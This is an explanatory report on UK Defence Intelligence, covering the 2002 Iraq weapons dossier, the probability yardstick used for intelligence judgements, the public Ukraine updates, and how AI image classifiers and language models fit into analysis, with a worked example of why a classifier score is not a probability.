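# UK Defence Intelligence: probability judgements, AI in analysis and assessments of adversary AI

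## What Defence Intelligence is, and how the Iraq weapons dossier changed it

Defence Intelligence (DI) is the intelligence organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence. It employs nearly 4,000 military and civilian staff. Its main job is to assess information from agents, satellites, intercepted messages, diplomats and newspapers, and to tell commanders and ministers what it probably means. Since December 2025, DI has been the core of a larger structure, the Military Intelligence Services (MIS).

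Most of what DI writes is secret. The main exception is its part in the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, because official inquiries later published minutes and testimony from the people who worked on it. Much of how British analysts now handle uncertainty stems from that episode.

### Collecting secrets and assessing them

Britain's three civilian agencies mostly collect intelligence. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, better known as MI6) runs human sources abroad, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts signals, and the Security Service (MI5) works against spies and terrorists at home. DI also collects intelligence, especially imagery, but it mainly produces all-source assessments, which are judgements about what secret and open information of every kind, taken together, implies. The clearest public account of the difference is in the Committee of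 Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler.

An agent's report goes through several stages before a minister sees it. The agency that collected it checks whether the source had access to what he claims to know and whether he could be inventing it. Analysts then compare the report with others on the same subject. The next stage, assessment, is judging what all the reports mean together, and the mistakes to avoid there are mostly logical. For example, a photograph of lorries moving around a weapons factory may not independently confirm an agent's report that the factory has started work, because the agent may have drawn his conclusion from the same lorries. Expertise can also mislead. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that the object on a German test stand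 could not be a rocket, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets and the V-2 burned liquid fuel.

DI mainly serves the ministry's own commanders, planners and the people who buy equipment, but other departments also read its reports. The Ministry of Defence's public web page on the organisation, *Military Intelligence Services*, lists specialists in many fields, including missile technology, chemical weapons, medicine, space and the Arctic, and mentions support to export controls.

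The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) is at the top of the system and meets weekly in the Cabinet Office. The heads of the three agencies, the Chief of Defence Intelligence (CDI) and senior policy officials agree assessments there for ministers, working from drafts by a small Assessments Staff. In 2002 the JIC issued one agreed text, with no notes of dissent. Some readers believed that "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows" carried different weights, but other witnesses told the Butler committee that no glossary existed and that drafters used their natural language.

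### From the Defence Intelligence Staff to the Military Intelligence Services

The ministry formed the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) in 1964 by merging the intelligence staffs of the Navy, Army and RAF with the civilian Joint Intelligence Bureau. It later dropped "Staff" from the name. In 2012 it put DI under a new Joint Forces Command, which became Strategic Command in 2019 and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command in 2025.

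The official reason for the latest change is speed. According to the Ministry of Defence's press release of 12 December 2025, *UK launches new Military Intelligence Services as hostile threats surge*, the MIS puts every defence intelligence unit under one organisation for the first time. Led by the CDI, it includes the units of the three services, UK Space Command and the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs operations overseas. A new Defence Intelligence Academy trains its people, and a new Defence Counter-Intelligence Unit brings together the staff who protect the nuclear deterrent, weapons projects and other sensitive programmes from foreign spies. The ministry said that hostile intelligence activity against it had risen by more than 50% in a year, but it gave no underlying figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from more spying and how much from better detection.

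In *From Reform to Results* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, David Gioe and Will Styles accept that British defence intelligence was fragmented and that a single structure could help. But defence intelligence staff move on every two or three years, and promotion rewards general management over deep knowledge of subjects such as Russian air defence. Gioe and Styles see little evidence that the MIS will change either practice. They add that DI has rarely had the standing of MI5, SIS and GCHQ, and that the agencies do not fully recognise one another's security clearances. The National Cyber Force, which defence and the civilian agencies own jointly, avoided some of these problems, but the MIS belongs to defence alone. They call the MIS an incremental reform that could turn into a rebranding exercise.

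Their worry about careers has a precedent in the run-up to the Iraq war, when neither the CDI nor his deputy was an intelligence specialist. The present CDI, Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who took over in July 2026, has held several intelligence posts, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence's next top intelligence officer appointed* (2026). Gioe and Styles also say that access to closely held intelligence will test the reform. Strong evidence supports this, because in 2002 a limit on who could read one report did real damage.

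### The September 2002 dossier

On 3 September 2002 the prime minister, Tony Blair, announced that the government would publish a paper on Iraq's weapons. It appeared three weeks later, on the day Parliament returned to debate Iraq. The Assessments Staff drafted it under John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, and it was the first public document to carry the JIC's authority.

The dossier said that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, had developed mobile laboratories for making biological ones, was still working on nuclear weapons and had sought uranium in Africa. It also said that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

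That figure rested on one SIS report from the end of August, in which an established source passed on what a senior Iraqi officer had said. The report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into place for an attack. It did not specify which munitions, or where they would be moved from and to. The Assessments Staff took it to mean battlefield weapons going from forward stores to nearby units, which soldiers would have expected. Neither the JIC's classified assessment nor the dossier explained this, so a reader could as easily have thought the figure referred to long-range missiles.

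### What the specialists objected to

Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert, made the relevant DIS documents public, and *The issues which arise* (Hutton, 2004) reproduces several of them. On 17 September a member of the DIS branch for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons wrote to the Assessments Staff that the 45-minute sentence in the dossier's summary was "rather strong since it is based on a single source". The analyst proposed "intelligence suggests" instead.

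Brian Jones, the head of the branch, came back from leave the next day to find some of his staff unhappy, his chemical weapons analyst in particular. (Opinion was not uniform. Kelly, who advised the branch and was reading the draft in its offices, told Jones he thought it was good.) Jones had three worries about the 45 minutes:

- The information was second-hand.
- The report did not separate chemical from biological weapons, although biological agents take so long to act that 45 minutes would seldom matter.
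- Supporting evidence was thin, with no sign of recent weapons production or field trials.

He never asked the drafters to leave the claim out. He could accept "indicates" in the main text, but thought the summary and Blair's foreword stated it too strongly.

On 19 September Jones set out the branch's remaining reservations in a minute to his managers. His staff had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had produced chemical agent since 1998, "although our judgement is that it has probably done so". They were more convinced that it had produced biological agent, but would not say they "know" this. They also objected to the statement that Saddam Hussein did not regard these weapons only as a last resort, which they considered a sensible assumption but not one shown by the intelligence they had seen.

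The branch and the dossier's drafters agreed about what was likely but disagreed about how much certainty the evidence justified. The forces that entered Iraq found no significant stocks and no evidence of recent production, which also counted against the branch's "probably". Jones and his staff knew no more about Iraq than the drafters did, but they understood the evidence better.

### The report they did not see

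Jones's managers told him that another report, which his branch could not read, justified the firm wording on chemical production. SIS had issued it on 11 September, from a new source whose reliability it was still assessing. It said that Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agent and was building more facilities. SIS hoped to get much more from this source and, to protect him, sent the report to very few senior readers. The chief of SIS briefed Blair on the source on 12 September and warned him that the source was unproven.

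The people able to judge the report technically were therefore the people who never saw it. SIS withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003.

Jones had the impression on 19 September that "the shutters were coming down", according to The Independent's report of his evidence. His minute reached Anthony Cragg, the deputy CDI, late that day. Cragg told the Hutton inquiry that it surprised him because he thought the matter was settled. At a Cabinet Office meeting on 17 September, SIS had vouched for the source of the 45-minute report, and the Assessments Staff had argued that the summary also drew on years of knowledge about Iraqi chemical weapons and the arrangements for commanding them. Cragg did not discuss the minute with Jones or take it to Scarlett. He reread the draft, was satisfied with it, and was on leave the next day. The CDI, Air Marshal Joe French, then saw the minute and cleared the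 dossier on behalf of the DIS. The JIC did not meet to discuss the final draft, and any member who did not object by the deadline was assumed to be content with it.

### Distorted, or badly worded?

In May 2003 the BBC journalist Andrew Gilligan reported a source's claim that Downing Street had ordered the dossier "sexed up", and that the government probably knew the 45-minute figure was wrong. Hutton dismissed the charge that the government had knowingly embellished the dossier, and the Butler committee said it had seen no evidence for this either. Cragg and French testified that they were content with the text, and Cragg called the drafting rigorous.

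On 17 September, the draft contradicted itself. The summary stated the 45-minute claim without qualification, while the main text said that Iraq's forces "may be able to" deploy the weapons in that time. The DIS wanted a softer summary. Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, queried the weaker wording in the main text. Scarlett wrote back to Campbell that the language "has been tightened", and the published text said that Iraq's forces "are able to" do it. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report, records that Cragg answered "Yes" to the suggestion that Scarlett had tightened the text in response to Campbell's points but not the DIS's. Scarlett replied that officials had discussed the DIS points before Campbell's minute arrived. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the drafters removed the contradiction by strengthening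 the main text rather than softening the summary.

In *What weapons dossier should have said*, Jones (2004) objected to Blair's description of his concerns as "hardly earth-shattering". In *What they didn't tell us about WMD*, Jones (2006) still considered deliberate deception by the British and American governments the main unsettled issue. The documents support a narrower charge than Gilligan's. They show that officials chose the more certain wording despite a written objection from their own specialists. They do not show that anyone published a claim he believed to be false, and the DIS never said that the 45-minute report was false.

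### What Butler found

The Butler committee printed JIC assessments from 2002 beside the dossier, and the loss of caveats is easiest to see that way.

| Subject | Classified JIC assessment | Published dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | Intelligence on the weapons programmes "is sporadic and patchy" | Secret intelligence "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
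| Readiness | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" | Iraq's forces "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes" |
| Nuclear programme | "Although there is very little intelligence", the JIC judges that Iraq is pursuing one | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |

Experienced readers of JIC papers would have found the warnings in the body of the text, but the dossier left them out, so the public did not see them. Blair told the Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The committee called the missing warnings a serious weakness. The JIC was partly at fault, because its own key judgements, which a busy minister reads first, had also left out the limits of the evidence.

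The committee agreed with Jones's objections to the 45-minute claim and to the dossier's certainty about chemical agent. It also said that senior managers should have arranged for DIS experts to see the SIS report. Its overall verdict is less clear. It said that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond. Yet it also said that the handling of the withheld report led to a stronger assessment of chemical weapons production than the available intelligence justified. Perhaps the committee counted that report as good intelligence at the time in the first statement but not in the second, though it did not say so.

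### What changed

The committee considered taking the DIS out of the ministry and making it a separate agency. It decided against this, because the armed forces relied on the DIS for everything from planning to operations, and asked for closer ties with the other agencies instead. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), a progress paper with the same main title as Butler's, set out the results:

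- **Access.** The DIS and SIS agreed a procedure for widening the readership of sensitive reports when necessary, and the government extended it to MI5, GCHQ and other departments.
- **Dissent.** DIS civilians got a nominated officer to whom they could take professional concerns. If the JIC cannot agree, its chairman now notes the dissenting view on the front of the assessment.
- **Evidence.** Each JIC assessment gained a box describing how much intelligence lies behind it.
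- **Challenge.** The Assessments Staff grew by about a third, with a standing team to test its drafts.

The government did not fully accept the Butler committee's recommendation that the deputy CDI be an intelligence specialist unless there was good reason otherwise. The ministry saw the advantages but said the post needed wider skills, and it promised more staff development.

The most lasting change was a new Cabinet Office post, the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). It grew out of Butler's suggestion that analysis should become a specialism with its own career path. The government made the holder responsible for advising on recruitment, careers and analytical methods, and for developing training for analysts across departments. PHIA now sets the standards for all-source assessment, including DI's.

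Butler asked the intelligence community to reconsider how it expressed uncertainty but did not recommend a method. The Chief of the Assessments Staff responded by reissuing guidance on language. The probability yardstick, a common scale that ties words such as "probably" to numbers, came later.

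## The probability yardstick and its use in public updates on Ukraine

Under the probability yardstick, an analyst first estimates how probable a judgement is and then uses the word assigned to the range that estimate falls in. In the argument over the 2002 dossier, nobody quantified the difference between "suggests" and "shows".

The idea is much older than the Iraq war. Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official had asked him what odds he meant by "serious possibility", a phrase in a 1951 estimate about Yugoslavia. Kent proposed a scale of seven categories with numbers attached, but the CIA did not adopt it.

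### Where the British scale came from

DI developed the British version, which a short public article by Defence Intelligence (2023) dates to the early 2000s. Philip Davies, who directs an intelligence studies centre at Brunel University, writes in *The Defence Intelligence Daily 'Intelligence Update'* that the scale came out of an internal DI review of analytical methods, led by Stuart Jack after the Iraq war, and was originally called the Uncertainty Yardstick. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami (2018), dates the scale to the mid-2000s and also links it to Iraq.

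These accounts conflict only if "early 2000s" means before the 2003 invasion, and it probably doesn't. In the minutes published by the Hutton inquiry, staff argue about wording without appealing to any scale, which would have been the obvious thing to do if one had existed. Jack's role is harder to confirm. The government's 2005 response to the Butler Review does not mention a DI scale, but it describes a study of analysis across the whole intelligence community, led by an unnamed senior Foreign Office official. That may be the review Davies means, though Davies calls it DI's own. The mid-2000s is the best estimate for the scale's origin, and the link to Jack rests on Davies's account.

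### The seven terms

PHIA now sets the scale for all UK analysts. The current version comes from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the earlier one from a 2012 DI guidance note that Dhami reproduces. PHIA treats the boundaries as approximate.

| Term | Current range | Earlier DI range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Below 10% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Below 10% |
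| Unlikely | 25–35% | 15–20% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 25–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 55–70% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Above 90% |

The earlier scale had six levels, because "remote" and "highly unlikely" shared one. The biggest change is to "realistic possibility", which used to cover a quarter of the scale. An event with a 30% chance was a "realistic possibility" under the old scale and is "unlikely" under the new one. Someone comparing an old assessment with a recent one could therefore think a threat had become less likely when its probability had not changed.

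The Intelligence Updates, DI's short public assessments of the war in Ukraine, used the seven-term scale. DI's 2023 article explaining the updates' vocabulary described seven ranges. About a year later, Davies still applied the older numbers to the updates and took "highly likely" to mean 75–85%. DI's own article is the better evidence, although it does not give the date DI switched scales.

DI says that it left gaps between the ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. Nobody can tell a 76% chance from a 79% one in this kind of work, so a scale without gaps would imply sharper boundaries than analysts can find. But the gaps leave some estimates without a term. The most awkward is 50%, an analyst's estimate when the evidence is evenly balanced. The American scale calls this a "roughly even chance". As Dhami objected about the gaps in the earlier scale, analysts may have to shift a judgement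 up or down to reach a term.

PHIA also tells analysts to avoid words that hint at a judgement without making one, as in "if X were to occur then Y might happen". A 2016 DI handbook, which Davies quotes, calls "can", "could", "might", "may" and even "possible" the equivalent of weasel words. A statement that something "might" happen can hardly ever turn out wrong, and it doesn't help the reader decide what to prepare for.

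Probability is separate from confidence. An event can be "likely" on the evidence of five independent sources or of one untested agent, and a minister should know which. Analysts therefore also give a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, using a PHIA tool that covers three things:

- the information and sources behind the judgement
- how rigorously the analysts examined them
- how complex the subject is and how fast it is changing

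A written statement accompanies the rating, explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Under these rules the dossier's 45-minute claim would presumably have carried a low rating and a note that it rested on a single second-hand report. Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Dhami cites a study by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser of 379 declassified American estimates, written between 1964 and 1994, in which analysts had mixed up the two.

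### Combining judgements

Probabilities expressed in words are hard to combine. Suppose that an offensive will go ahead only if a bridge survives, which is "likely", and fuel arrives, which is "highly likely", and that the two events are independent. The probability of both is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 at the low ends of the ranges and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 at the high ends. The resulting range of 44% to 67.5% runs from "realistic possibility", across the gap above 50%, into "likely". No single term covers it, and the analyst cannot say whether the offensive is more likely than not.

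A further independent condition, also "likely", would lower the range to about 24–51%, even though each condition will probably be met. If the fuel has to cross the same bridge, the conditions are not independent and multiplying their probabilities is wrong. Without knowing how closely the two conditions are linked, the analyst could only say that the chance of both being met lies between 35% and 75%.

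*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, in which people were asked to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Some were given the probabilities in words and others as numbers. People given single numbers, such as 0.75, were significantly more accurate and more consistent. This held for both intelligence analysts and other people, and after accounting for calculator use. Part of the reason was that people given words more often guessed instead of working out the answer.

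In the last experiment, the researchers also tested numerical ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and these were no better than words. This matters for the yardstick because it defines terms such as "likely" as ranges.

### Scoring judgements

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the judgements turn out to be true. Suppose DI made 100 "highly likely" judgements and later learned the truth about each. If 80 to 90 were right, the analysts were well calibrated. If only 60 were right, they were overconfident, and if 98 were right, they could have used a stronger term. Small batches are weak evidence of calibration, because even if every judgement has exactly an 80% chance of being right, 14 or fewer out of 20 will be correct about one time in five.

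The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the scorer takes "highly likely" as 85%, the middle of its range, each correct judgement scores 0.0225 and each wrong one 0.7225. The average is 0.1275 if 85 out of 100 judgements are right, and 0.3025 if 60 are right, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

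If a fifth of all threatened coups take place, an analyst who gives every one a 20% chance is well calibrated but of little use. Dhami notes that the Brier score can be split to show calibration separately from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Analysts who follow the official standards already produce most of the information needed to score their accuracy. According to PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgement should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The standards do not require anyone to check later whether judgements were correct.

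### What readers take the words to mean

PHIA says it chose terms and ranges to fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The experiments support this for some of the terms, but "realistic possibility" does badly in every experiment.

Dhami's 2018 study sampled 26 analysts at random from one UK intelligence organisation. Each saw 11 circles, shaded black from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. Together they used 145 distinct phrases. They used "unlikely" for chances from 10% to 40%. None used "realistic possibility", then DI's term for 25% to 50%.

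*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested the current terms on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group and estimated the probability that each was a member. In one version a yardstick term labelled each link, and in the other two the links varied in darkness or thickness. The median answers for "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely" were 30%, 70% and 85%, all within PHIA's ranges. But the median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, against an intended 45%, so the typical participant took it to mean that membership was more likely than not, the opposite of what British analysts mean. Participants misread "remote chance" even more badly. It is meant to be the lowest term on the scale, but its median was 30%, three times that of "highly unlikely".

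The participants were not native English speakers and had no copy of the scale, so British officials would probably do better, though NATO allies also read British assessments. When the same term came up twice on the chart, participants gave the same number 84% of the time, so their disagreement with one another was not due to carelessness. The shaded and thickened lines were no improvement over words.

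In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports on an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. They put percentages on a list of phrases and chose the stronger phrase in each of a series of pairs. Answers for "realistic possibility" varied more than for any other phrase. The respondents chose to take the quiz, so they are not a random sample, but they are unlikely to be worse at it than the general public.

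Printing the numerical range beside each probability term is a simple way to reduce misreading. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Without any guide, the participants' ranges overlapped with the official American ones by 32% on average. When the numbers were in brackets directly after the words, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to a table of the scale, or a note that appeared when the mouse pointer was over the words, made no substantial difference. Readers evidently don't look things up, so a yardstick printed elsewhere in a document may help less than PHIA hopes.

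### Words or numbers?

PHIA uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Analysts also tend to prefer words. Dhami cites research in which Canadian analysts found numbers hard to produce and worried that managers would use them to grade their performance.

Dhami and David Mandel, a Canadian researcher who has worked with her on several of these studies, favour numbers because they mean the same thing to everyone, and people can calculate with them and check them against events. Analysts who fear false precision can give a range, such as 55% to 70%, though Mandel's own experiment found that ranges lose the arithmetic advantage of single numbers.

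A better reply to PHIA's objection is that British analysts already have a separate way to show that a judgement is shaky. "About 60%, low confidence" does not imply much precision. The yardstick also defines its words by numbers, which undercuts part of the objection. PHIA cites no evidence that ministers read too much into figures, while there is good evidence that people misread words. Analysts could at least print the range beside the term each time, and drop "realistic possibility".

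### The Intelligence Updates

The Updates use this vocabulary publicly. DI tweeted what it believed to be Vladimir Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine in February 2022. After the invasion it posted a map and one to three sets of bullet points each day. By mid-May it had cut the text to one post a day. Davies still described the series as daily in early 2024.

In RUSI's *The 'Ukraine Model' for Intelligence Disclosure May Not be the New Normal*, RAF officer Jack Duffield reports that some posts drew hundreds of thousands of views and that more than 50,000 people a day were still reading them on X in November 2023. He considers them an effective answer to Russian disinformation. DI did not start a similar series for the war between Israel and Hamas. The one major British disclosure about that war came from the prime minister, who said six days after the explosion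 at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital that a missile fired from within Gaza had "likely" caused it. On the yardstick, "likely" leaves a 25–45% chance of some other cause, and Duffield doubts that such a hedged judgement means much to the general public.

Jeffrey Michaels (2022), in RUSI's *Ukraine: The Daily Intelligence Event*, was unimpressed by the Updates. One made the obvious point that heavy artillery in crowded cities greatly increases the risk of civilian casualties. Most of the content had already appeared in the press, sometimes days before, and independent analysts using open sources did better. The Updates also dealt almost entirely with Russia and hardly examined Ukraine's forces. Michaels thought that they attracted attention because of who had written them, and that their main purpose was publicity for DI and the ministry.

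Davies replied that Michaels should have judged the Updates as current intelligence, which reports what has just changed, rather than as the long-range assessment that the Joint Intelligence Committee produces. Checking takes time in a war full of disinformation. When Ukraine shot down a Russian A-50 radar aircraft in January 2024, the Update came almost three days after the first unconfirmed reports, which Davies considers fast. He defended the focus on Russia on the grounds that comparing friendly and enemy forces is the job of military planners, not intelligence officers.

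This answer is good on the delays and fair on the neglect of Ukraine. It is weaker on the sentence about artillery, which was not new and did not need checking.

### What was "highly likely" in Dnipro?

Davies criticises how the Updates use the yardstick. On 17 January 2023 DI wrote that an AS-4 anti-ship missile, launched from a Tu-22M3 bomber, "highly likely struck" a block of flats in Dnipro, killing at least 40 people. DI could have been unsure whether anything hit the building, whether the strike caused the deaths, or whether the missile was an AS-4. As written, "highly likely" seems to apply to the strike itself, which was hardly in question.

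Davies would write that it is highly likely that the missile which struck the flats was an AS-4 launched from a Tu-22M3. This is much clearer, although it still gives a single probability for both the type of missile and the type of aircraft.

In other Updates, the word "likely" adds nothing. In November 2023 DI wrote that Russia's Lancet attack drones had "likely been one of the most effective new capabilities" of the past year. Davies asks what is uncertain about that. DI could simply have called them among the most effective. Its use of "likely" was clear enough a month earlier, when it wrote that Russia's bomber force had likely almost used up its stock of one type of missile that spring.

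Davies concludes from such examples that DI's analysts insert the approved phrases to satisfy a rule, and that the habit probably extends to their classified work. The examples support the first claim better than the second. Short social media posts may be drafted and edited differently from secret assessments, and Davies offers no classified text for comparison.

Neither Michaels nor Davies scored the Updates for accuracy. Davies expected scoring to wait until the fighting ends and more facts come out. A scorer would first have to decide what the Dnipro sentence means, and would probably have to discard the Lancet one because no observation could show whether it was right. The judgement about missile stocks could be checked if Russian records became available. Even then, the score would not represent DI's overall record, because officials probably select the published items from classified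 briefings, as Michaels suspects.

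## How Defence Intelligence uses AI in analysis

Some AI tools in British intelligence work produce numbers that look like the probabilities behind the yardstick's terms but mean something different. Most of the documented tools sort material so that analysts know what to look at first. The public evidence comes mainly from contract notices and briefings for industry, which describe what the tools are for more than how well they work.

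### Satellite images

The best-documented tool is SPOTTER, which searches satellite images for objects of military interest. According to the contract award notice, Contracts Finder's *SPOTTER ML OPS (Data Scientist Team)* (2026), it classifies the objects it detects so that the ministry's imagery analysts can examine the most important images first. The ministry gave PA Consulting a £1.83 million contract to supply data scientists from April 2026 to March 2028. "ML ops" means machine learning operations, the work of running, monitoring and updating models.

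The notice does not mention DI, but other evidence links DI to SPOTTER. The campaign group Drone Wars UK puts SPOTTER under Defence Intelligence in its public list, *UK military AI programmes*. An earlier SPOTTER contract, dated April to June 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024), has the postcode of RAF Wyton in Cambridgeshire, where DI has purpose-built facilities.

It is harder to tell whether SPOTTER is in full service, but it is probably in use in some form. The trade magazine Defence and Security, apparently in early 2024, described it as a project that the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's central AI team, took on partly to learn what stops the armed forces from using AI. By May 2026, Drone Wars UK thought that it "appears to be in operation" at Corsham in Wiltshire. A two-year contract for operations is consistent with that, though data scientists also run long trials.

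The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence AI Playbook* (2024) describes an unnamed satellite image tool that closely matches SPOTTER. The software flags images that contain objects of interest, or significant changes in places of interest, and a web page shows the analyst which to open first. The analyst remains responsible for interpreting them. Users can also build sets of training images to improve later versions. Developers can't always get modern tools onto classified systems, so they may have to build a model elsewhere without real images, and it may then perform worse on real ones.

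An analyst who checks the flagged images will catch false alarms but not the images the software missed. Analysts may never open an image that the software puts at the bottom of the queue. To measure how much the tool misses, they would have to examine a random sample of the images it did not flag. Neither the contract notices nor the Playbook gives an error rate.

Drone Wars UK also lists SQUINTER under DI. It does the same job with synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The group infers that it, too, is running at Corsham.

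### Text and data

ODYSSEY is a broader programme with a firmer link to DI. *UK StratCom Programme ODYSSEY early market engagement event*, a notice from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, says a DI director is the programme's senior responsible owner, the official who answers for its delivery. Defence Digital, the ministry's IT organisation, is building it. The programme is meant to bring together data from separate systems, including some not connected to other networks, and give analysts better tools to work on it. An earlier techUK notice, *Defence Digital Project ODYSSEY early market engagement event*, invited companies to a briefing in May 2022 and said the project would replace labour-intensive processing.

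Progress on ODYSSEY looks slow. A tender notice on the procurement site Stotles sought a company to develop an early "alpha" version into a "beta" one, using automation and machine learning to "augment the Analyst". A notice on Find a Tender (2025) concerned a contractor for the architecture that joins ODYSSEY's parts. These documents describe what the ministry wants from ODYSSEY, but they do not show which machine learning tools DI's analysts now have or how anyone checks the results.

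The Ministry of Defence also describes several tools that would suit DI's work, but it does not attribute them to DI:

- **Document search.** Software finds related information across large collections of documents and draws the connections as a network. The ministry gives intelligence analysis as one use.
- **Radio signals.** A tool compares a recorded waveform with a labelled library, much as a music recognition app does, and reports the likely source with a measure of confidence.
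- **Language models.** A pilot gave staff across defence a secure connection to commercial models in the cloud, so that the ministry could evaluate them. The Defence AI Centre also had a language model project called MODGPT, which may be the same one.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to DI's use of language models. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence said it aimed to make frontier models, the most capable ones, available as soon as possible "across all classifications". Staff on at least some secret systems therefore presumably lacked them in June. DI does much of its work on such systems, so its analysts may have waited longer than other staff.

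*The Defence Investment Plan*, also from the Ministry of Defence, promises that the new Military Intelligence Services will adopt critical technologies faster and operate at "machine speed". Its chapter on intelligence names no AI tool for analysts, and the ministry keeps most of the planned investments classified. When Sir Julian Lewis asked in the Commons about the ministry's expertise, Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired a Defence Committee inquiry into AI, replied that her sub-committee still lacked "a clear picture" of the ministry's AI work.

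Other defence AI programmes have a different purpose. The Army's ASGARD connects sensors to weapons so that soldiers can find and strike targets faster. The ministry has signed up 26 firms for it, according to Computer Weekly. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* describes a £2.5 million competition, sponsored by a new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, for software that recognises military objects. SPOTTER uses the same technique, but the taskforce serves the whole ministry.

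The separation may not last, because the investment plan's future spending on intelligence includes the "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. A computer's label on a satellite image could then reach someone choosing a target, and misunderstanding the number attached to it would matter much more.

### What a score of 0.85 means

An image classifier's score measures how well a picture fits one of the categories the software was trained on, compared with the others. A typical classifier divides a total of 1 among its categories, so even a vehicle of a completely unfamiliar type can get a high score in one of them. A score of 0.85 for "missile launcher" therefore does not by itself mean that there is an 85% chance the vehicle is a missile launcher, or justify writing "highly likely".

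Developers can test whether the scores work as probabilities. Suppose they show the classifier 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and 340 of the launchers and 60 of the others score about 0.85. Of those 400 vehicles, 85% are launchers, so the classifier is well calibrated at this score. But this result depends on half of the test vehicles being launchers.

Now suppose the satellite photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which only 100 are launchers. If the classifier performs as it did in the test, 34% of the launchers and 6% of the other vehicles will score about 0.85. That makes 34 launchers and 594 other vehicles, so the chance that a vehicle with this score is a launcher is 34 ÷ 628, or about 5%.

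The general method is Bayes' rule. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher after seeing its score equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times as often launchers get that score as other vehicles do. Here the multiplier is 34 ÷ 6, or about 5.7.

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Chance that one scoring 0.85 is a launcher | Nearest yardstick term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85% | Highly likely |
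| 1 in 5 | 59% | Likely |
| 1 in 10 | 39% | Realistic possibility |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Remote chance |

The same score can therefore justify almost any term on the scale. To choose one, the analyst has to estimate how common launchers are at that site. That estimate depends on knowing which units are based there and what they normally do, which the image doesn't show.

A 5% chance that an image shows launchers is far too low to report that they are present, but it may be enough to justify opening that image next. This is a good reason to use such tools for sorting, as SPOTTER does, and to be much more careful about passing their scores to commanders.

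Suppose one vehicle in five at a site looks like a launcher, but half of these are decoys good enough to fool the classifier. The chance that a vehicle scoring 0.85 is a real launcher falls from 59% to about 29%, which is "unlikely", even though its score stays the same. An enemy can also hide real launchers under netting, so a lack of detections is weak evidence that none are there.

The analyst needs independent evidence to guard against decoys, and a second classifier trained on the same pictures would not provide it. The word "confidence" can also mislead, because a classifier's "confidence score" is about one image, while an analytical confidence rating covers the whole basis for a judgement. A commander probably wants to know why the launchers have moved or whether they will fire this month, which cannot be determined from the classifier's output.

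Language models pose a related risk because they learn from general writing, in which "likely" has no fixed range. A model that summarises a secret assessment might change "realistic possibility" to "likely", or drop a caveat to save space. The 2002 dossier omitted caveats in much the same way. An analyst could catch this by comparing every probability term in the summary with the original, but that would take up some of the time saved.

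### How senior officials treat AI evidence

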